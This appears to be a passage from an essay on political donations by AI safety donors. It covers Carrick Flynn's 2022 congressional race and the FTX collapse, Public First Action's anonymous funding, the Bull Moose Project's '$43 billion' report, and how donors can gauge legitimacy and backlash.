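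If new donors stay away, candidates will depend more on people who have already given. Another gift does little further harm to those donors' careers, but the $7,000 limit keeps them from making up for the missing donors in any one race.

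## Weighing legitimacy and backlash

Some critics say political giving for AI safety is wrong because it gives a few rich people influence that voters never granted them. Others say it fails because voters and politicians stop trusting a cause with so much money behind it. Either objection can be right without the other. A secret gift that changes a law might be an abuse of wealth even if it does AI safety no harm, and a small, fully disclosed gift could be fair and still cost a candidate votes. Effective altruists faced both objections in 2022, when one of the richest among them tried to get a political newcomer elected to Congress.

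### Carrick Flynn's campaign

Oregon gained a new congressional district after the 2020 census, and nine Democrats ran in its first primary. One of them, Carrick Flynn, had grown up poor in the state, gone to Yale Law School, and worked on AI and pandemics at Oxford and Georgetown before moving back in 2020. He had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. His main backer was Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Flynn said he had never spoken to Bankman-Fried.

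Protect Our Future spent $11.4 million on the race, a record for a single PAC in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022). Nearly $940,000 of that paid for attacks on Andrea Salinas, the state legislator who was Flynn's main rival. Another $846,000 came through Justice Unites Us, a super PAC meant to support Asian Americans in politics. Flynn is white, and the group had made no other independent expenditure. It reported the spending in April but didn't have to name Protect Our Future as its donor until after the primary.

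House Majority PAC, which has close ties to House Democratic leaders, added about $1 million. Including the $830,000 the campaign had raised by April, the total was about $14 million, and roughly 87% of it came from Protect Our Future.

The money soon became the main story about Flynn. In February, Salinas was already using the spending on his behalf to raise funds, according to Willamette Week's *Super PAC Spending on Oregon’s New Congressional District* (2022). In April, six of his rivals jointly condemned House Majority PAC for intervening, and Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon called its decision "flat-out wrong", VanderHart reported for the state's public broadcaster in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* (2022). A super PAC that supports Hispanic Democrats complained that party leaders were spending against Salinas. MIT Technology Review's *Inside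 effective altruism* (2022) quotes a constituent who called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds" and mentions another who thought he was a Russian bot.

Flynn came second to Salinas, although his side spent about 12 times as much per vote as hers, according to Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022). The newspaper also describes weaknesses in his campaign besides the money. Flynn never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he annoyed environmentalists by criticizing protections for the spotted owl.

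Bankman-Fried had said on a podcast that he sometimes worried about a backlash, but that for someone who wants to do good, "there's a limit to how much it makes sense to worry about the PR."

### What his supporters concluded

*Some potential lessons from Carrick's congressional bid*, written by a supporter as the results came in, argues that the bad press hurt Flynn and Bankman-Fried but barely affected effective altruism. Opponents attacked the crypto money and Flynn's thin record in Oregon, while two major articles about his links to effective altruism were mostly positive. Bankman-Fried had also spent $1–2 million supporting each of several other candidates. Their rivals called them tools of the crypto industry too, but these candidates had political experience and the attacks mostly failed. The writer concluded that future candidates should hold local office first.

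That comparison suggests big outside money does the most damage when a candidate has no local support to offset it. But the size of the spending may also have mattered, since Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent at least five times as much backing Flynn as it did backing any of the others.

A Democratic organizer from the district replied to the post that FEC records showed fewer than 10 gifts to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas. About 450 gifts to Flynn had come from other states. The organizer thought, though this was only a guess, that the same money would have done much more for pandemic prevention if donors had used it to approach Salinas. Another reader reasonably asked whether there was any evidence that lobbying works better than backing a sympathetic candidate.

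Other supporters said they would make the same bet again. One calculated that spending $13 million for a 30% chance of winning the nomination, and then an 80% chance of winning the general election, came to about $50 million for a seat in Congress. This assumes Flynn had no chance without the money, and it leaves out any harm to the donors' reputation or their cause.

Some donors kept their doubts to themselves. One who had given the maximum and phoned voters admitted afterwards to worrying about the hostile coverage for months, but said nothing for fear of hurting Flynn's chances. In *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, an early donor says he might not have given if he had known a PAC would spend millions. A donor who relied on effective altruists' public discussion would therefore have heard too little about what was going wrong.

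### After FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022, only six months after the claim that bad press about Bankman-Fried had not spread to effective altruism. A jury later convicted him of fraud. The movement had grown steadily until 2022, and the collapse badly damaged it, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

The political work suffered more directly because so much of it depended on one family. Protect Our Future had raised $28 million by the end of June 2022, $23 million of it from Bankman-Fried. His brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that named Bankman-Fried as a major funder. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that people linked to FTX had led the movement's political efforts, so FTX took that organization down with it and "poisoned the well" for anyone who wanted to try again.

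Alexander also thinks effective altruists warned about AI so loudly in the early 2010s that they persuaded some people to found AI companies, and he partly blames the lull on the movement's resulting wariness of speaking out. Kaufman paused his own giving for lack of compelling candidates. Nobody seems to have published figures for effective altruists' political giving between 2022 and 2025, so it is hard to say how much of the lull FTX caused.

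Whatever caused the drop in giving, it was over by 2026, when AI safety donors were again giving tens of millions of dollars to super PACs. The appeals for Bores and Wiener asked many people for capped gifts, so one donor's bankruptcy can't wipe out the funding.

### Influence that voters did not grant

The legitimacy objection to such giving starts from political equality. Each citizen has one vote, but someone who spends $1 million on an election has far more influence than one vote gives. The donor may live thousands of miles from the district and hold beliefs about AI that few of its voters share. Voters cannot vote the donor out if those beliefs are badly wrong.

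Advertising can also hide what the donor cares about. Bankman-Fried's super PAC said it backed candidates who took pandemic planning seriously, but its advertisements presented Flynn as a friend to seniors and a creator of jobs. Flynn's own website put pandemics below jobs and health care. Voters who relied on the advertisements learned almost nothing about why so much money was spent to support him. In 2024, the crypto industry's super PAC similarly spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, without mentioning crypto.

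Voters still make the decision, as defenders can point out, and they rejected both Flynn and Bores. But besides helping to win votes, money gets known donors better access to congressional offices, as Kalla and Broockman's experiment found.

A better defence is that most of the public shares the donors' concern. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI is developing "too fast". Eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. If a rich industry is lobbying against what most people want, money on the other side may bring policy closer to public opinion. But the poll shows support for a general aim, not for a particular bill or candidate. A donor who relies on this defence has good reason to want advertisements that say openly what the money is for.

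Giving only to charities doesn't avoid the objection. The Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving has funded, pays for AI policy fellows to work in congressional and federal offices. This is legal, but Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. A tax-deductible grant for one such fellow may well buy more influence than a $7,000 gift to a campaign.

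### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but it doesn't name its donors. A voter who looks up who paid for an ad from one of its super PACs can trace about four fifths of the money to Public First Action, but not to the donors behind it. Oregonians, by contrast, learned who was behind Justice Unites Us, though only a few weeks after the primary.

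Transformer criticized the arrangement in April, arguing that anonymity is easier to defend when a group is polling or educating the public than when it is paying for election advertising. At the time, Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) group passing money to super PACs, while Leading the Future's super PAC named all its donors. The criticism carries some extra weight because Transformer's main funder is also the largest funder of AI safety.

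Michael Cohen, one of the few people who had given to the super PACs directly and under their own names, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". That description is accurate. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted $1.9 billion of undisclosed money in the 2024 federal elections. In each of the three elections up to 2024, groups that hide their donors gave super PACs more than such groups had ever reported spending on their own advertisements. But a common practice can still prevent voters from learning who is paying, and a group that campaigns for transparency invites people to hold it to a higher standard.

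The industry side isn't fully open either. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, didn't provide a list of donors to that group or two others when asked. Perplexity, an AI company with government contracts, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a separate entity, Perplex AI. These examples weaken the industry's complaints about Public First Action, though they don't show voters who is paying for Public First's advertisements.

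The most persuasive reason for anonymity is fear of retaliation, since a researcher could lose a government job over a gift on the public record. That is a good reason to protect someone who gives $5,000, but a weaker one for someone who gives $5 million, because the public has much more interest in knowing who the larger donor is. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors, so outsiders don't know whether fear explains the secrecy.

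Secrecy also hurts the group itself, because critics guess where its money comes from. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces the funding of Jobs and Democracy PAC to Anthropic through Public First Action. One reader of Transformer's report on the primary accused Bores of "taking millions from Anthropic". The terms of Anthropic's gifts rule this out, but Public First Action can't easily prove it without disclosing the money's actual source.

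Donors can solve their own part of the problem by giving directly to a super PAC, as Dario Amodei did. Transformer also lists gifts to Public First of $999,900 from Anthropic researcher Peter Lofgren and $500,000 from his colleague Shauna Kravec.

### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

Critics on the right often describe AI safety as the work of a small network of rich donors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in November 2025 that the network had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few people, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

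The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* gives figures for the claim. The Bull Moose Project is a conservative advocacy group. It shares an address and financial connections with an organization that Trump's former chief of staff oversees, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post critical of the report. The table compares the figures in the report's summary with what they seem to count.

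| Figure | Description in the summary | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| $5.9 billion | Money the network has already deployed | Includes $3.9 billion of grants by Coefficient Giving, which also funds global health and farm animal welfare |
| $37.8 billion | Money the network has publicly committed | Mainly the Anthropic co-founders' promises to give away 80% of their equity |
| $611 million | Combined political giving | Gifts by a broad group of donors, including $135 million from Moskovitz |
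| 99.8% | Share of political giving that went to Democrats | All $611 million in the summary, but only gifts by Anthropic's founders, board and employees in the press release |

The $43 billion is therefore mostly charitable money, and donors have not yet given most of that. The value of the founders' promises also rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. At the public offering price, the promises were worth about three times the report's figure, although nobody had promised any more money to politics.

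The political giving comes to $611 million, or 1.4% of the headline total. Even that is far more than AI safety donors have spent on elections. The Public First super PACs spent $26.4 million for and against candidates in 2026, less than a twentieth as much. The summary's "funder class" includes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who have both given heavily to Democrats for reasons that have little to do with AI.

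The two accounts of the 99.8% can't both be relied on, because Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, applies the figure to a much smaller group than the summary does. Neither account describes the 2026 campaign, in which Public First's Republican super PAC spent millions. The New York Post then changed the meaning of the $611 million by describing it as combined gifts to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organizations. Neither the summary nor the press release explains how the Bull Moose Project counted, so readers can't use them to settle these differences.

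Critics are right that a few donors supply much of the money for AI safety, and Coefficient Giving alone can decide whether many groups survive. But paying for most of a field's research and advocacy is different from buying policy. To show that donors have bought policy, critics would need to identify decisions that went the donors' way because of the money, and there is little public evidence of this. Bores lost, Congress has passed no licensing law, and the two main state laws are modest.

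The Stanford Review, a student publication, goes further and alleges that effective altruists planned the public alarm about AI in the summer of 2026. Its evidence is largely that the people involved had accounts on the same forum, worked for one another, dated one another or took money from the same funders. One would expect such ties in any small field. The Review also notes that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in protest, 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. The timing shows preparation, but people often brief a newspaper before announcing news.

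### Official inquiries

No official inquiry into this network of donors appears to have become public. The closest is one by two Republican House committee chairmen, who wrote to the Treasury and the IRS in September 2026 about groups opposing data centres. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) reports that they are asking whether charities served foreign interests and whether donor-advised funds hid the source of the money. The chairmen are targeting a network linked to Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire who lives in Shanghai, and don't name AI safety funders.

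The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, but the subpoenas were about safety incidents and consumer protection. It plans to subpoena other organizations. Bloomberg (2026) reported in May on a complaint about the transparency of AI super PACs, which denied breaking any rules. A watchdog group also said DREAM NYC, one of the super PACs that supported Bores, was close enough to his campaign to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

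Pressure on nonprofits is growing more generally. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators objected to reported Treasury plans to strip left-leaning groups, including the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, of their tax exemptions. They noted that federal law forbids senior officials from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. Private companies can apply pressure too. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Several of them called this intimidation.

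None of this shows wrongdoing by AI safety donors, but those who give anonymously may not stay anonymous. When the Singham-linked groups refused to hand over documents, the House committees subpoenaed them, and a future inquiry could demand records from Public First Action in the same way.

### "The industry spends more"

AI safety donors often answer the legitimacy objection by saying that the industry began spending on politics first and spends more. This reply is strong for lobbying, where companies outspend safety groups many times over. Without some money for safety lobbying, congressional staff would hear mostly from the companies.

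This reply is weaker in elections, where the two networks spent similar sums in 2026. In the Bores race, safety-backed super PACs outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. They could fairly say that Leading the Future had singled Bores out and that he needed defending. That justifies answering the attack, and perhaps matching it, but it's hard to see how it justifies another $11 million. Defenders of the spending could count Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher as opposing money, but Bloomberg wasn't spending on behalf of the AI industry.

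The reply doesn't work in a race where the industry isn't spending. A commenter on Transformer's article about disclosure accused Public First Action of helping Trump-aligned conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety defeat more moderate Republicans. The commenter also accused it of alienating the left by spending in divisive Democratic primaries. The commenter gave no figures, but a donor can check the charges race by race in the FEC's records.

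Larger totals for corporate spending don't help much either. *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, covers corporate money in federal elections whatever its purpose, so most of its total is uninformative about AI. Public Citizen also lists Anthropic's first $20 million to Public First Action alongside Meta's $65 million for state races as examples of corporate political money that the total leaves out.

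### Many capped gifts or one large one

To give a candidate $1 million within the legal limit, 143 people each have to decide that the candidate deserves $7,000, and their names go on the record. A billionaire can give a super PAC the same sum without persuading anyone. On this ground alone, capped gifts seem clearly more legitimate.

They are less so when the donors all take the same advice. If 143 people follow one adviser's private ranking, the adviser has almost as much influence as the billionaire, and voters may not know the adviser exists. The same worry arises when many donors work for one company. Anthropic's employees can give as individuals, but a voter who sees 45 of them on a candidate's donor list may reasonably wonder whether the company has an interest in the result. Few voters can spare $7,000, so even a large group of such donors is very unrepresentative of the public.

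Flynn's direct donors obeyed the limit and appeared in public filings, but hardly any of them lived in Oregon, so their donations did little to show that local people wanted him. The 750 gifts that Salinas received from Oregonians, many of them small, were much better evidence of local support. Out-of-state donors have a right to care who sits in a Congress that makes laws for everyone, but they do more for a candidate's legitimacy if they join local donors than if they replace them.

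### Whether the money discredits the cause

The backlash objection is serious mainly because AI safety is already popular. Passing a law in Congress usually takes votes from both parties, and a cause with broad support has a lot to lose if people come to see it as the project of one party or of a rich subculture. Political donations could create that impression even if all of them were legal and public.

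The Bores race offers some evidence. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him for accepting support from rival AI super PACs and for having worked at the software company Palantir. On the night he won, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", Transformer reported. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had officially spent anything on the race, but Lasher, who favours AI regulation, still found it useful to present the safety donors as another corporate interest.

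That embarrassed the donors but did little visible harm to the policy. Lasher had rejected the money, but he kept his commitments to a moratorium on new data centres and to limits on the government's use of AI for surveillance.

Partisan attacks may prove more harmful. In September 2026 the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Sacks called organizations linked to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). AFP reports that a White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families". From the left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) describes the movement as a justification for Silicon Valley's elite to hoard wealth.

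These attacks drew partly on political giving, but it probably didn't cause them. They began just after AI company leaders called for slower development, which the administration opposes because it wants to stay ahead of China. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) also cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left. Opponents could have called the movement partisan even if no member had ever given to a candidate.

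The attacks don't seem to have reduced public concern either. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and reports that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown during the administration's campaign. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement was growing again, though he has an interest in saying so. But a national poll can't show how the attacks affected Republican legislators, who are the people most likely to be put off. They may stay away from a bill that their voters like if the White House has called its supporters un-American. The number who have done so is unknown.

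Industry money provokes a backlash too. Leading the Future's attacks on Bores brought him favourable national coverage, and Greg Brockman dropped a planned gift after OpenAI's employees protested. Build American AI's campaign about Chinese technology drew embarrassing coverage when Wired reported that a marketing agency was offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the campaign's message.

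If voters distrust both sides equally, the industry may still benefit more than safety groups. Safety groups are the ones asking for new rules, and a legislator who avoids AI because it seems too politically risky leaves current law in place. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to pass a national framework. While Congress avoids the subject, state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain in place.

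### Signs that a gift is doing harm

A donor can start to gauge backlash by reading opponents' fundraising emails, because an opponent who raises money to fight a super PAC has found that its donors are a better target than the candidate. Salinas was asking her supporters for money to fight Protect Our Future about 11 weeks before the Oregon primary. The super PAC had reported spending less than $1.4 million by then, so it could still have kept about $10 million.

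The candidate's filings show where donors live. If the campaign has many large gifts from other states and almost none from the district, more outside money will make the imbalance worse. Comparing these filings with rivals' helps, because every candidate will have few local gifts in a district with few political donors.

Complaints from rivals mean little by themselves, since rivals would complain about any well-funded opponent. Criticism means more when it comes from people who share the donor's goals or have no stake in the race, as when Merkley, a Democratic senator, criticized his own party's super PAC. Another warning sign is when legislators who support a bill start returning gifts or asking a group not to endorse them. If they also start to drop the policy, the damage is much greater than what Lasher's speech did.

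For a lobbying campaign, the donor can look for backlash by counting a bill's sponsors in each party over time. If the bill gains Democrats and loses Republicans after a burst of political spending, the spending may be hurting it. The White House's actions could also have caused the shift, so the donor should check whether similar bills without such backing lost Republicans at the same time.

Some of the best information about a campaign is private, so before giving a second time, a donor can ask volunteers and earlier donors what they wouldn't say in public before the vote. A local organizer from outside the movement may be even more candid. If nobody involved can name a serious problem with the campaign, that is a reason to worry, because in 2022 people knew of several and kept quiet.

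A gift can also do harm that polls and election results won't show. A donor should ask the group for its advertisements and the names of its largest funders. If the advertisements never mention AI, or the group won't name its other funders even in confidence, the donor is helping to keep voters from judging the donors' arguments about AI for themselves.
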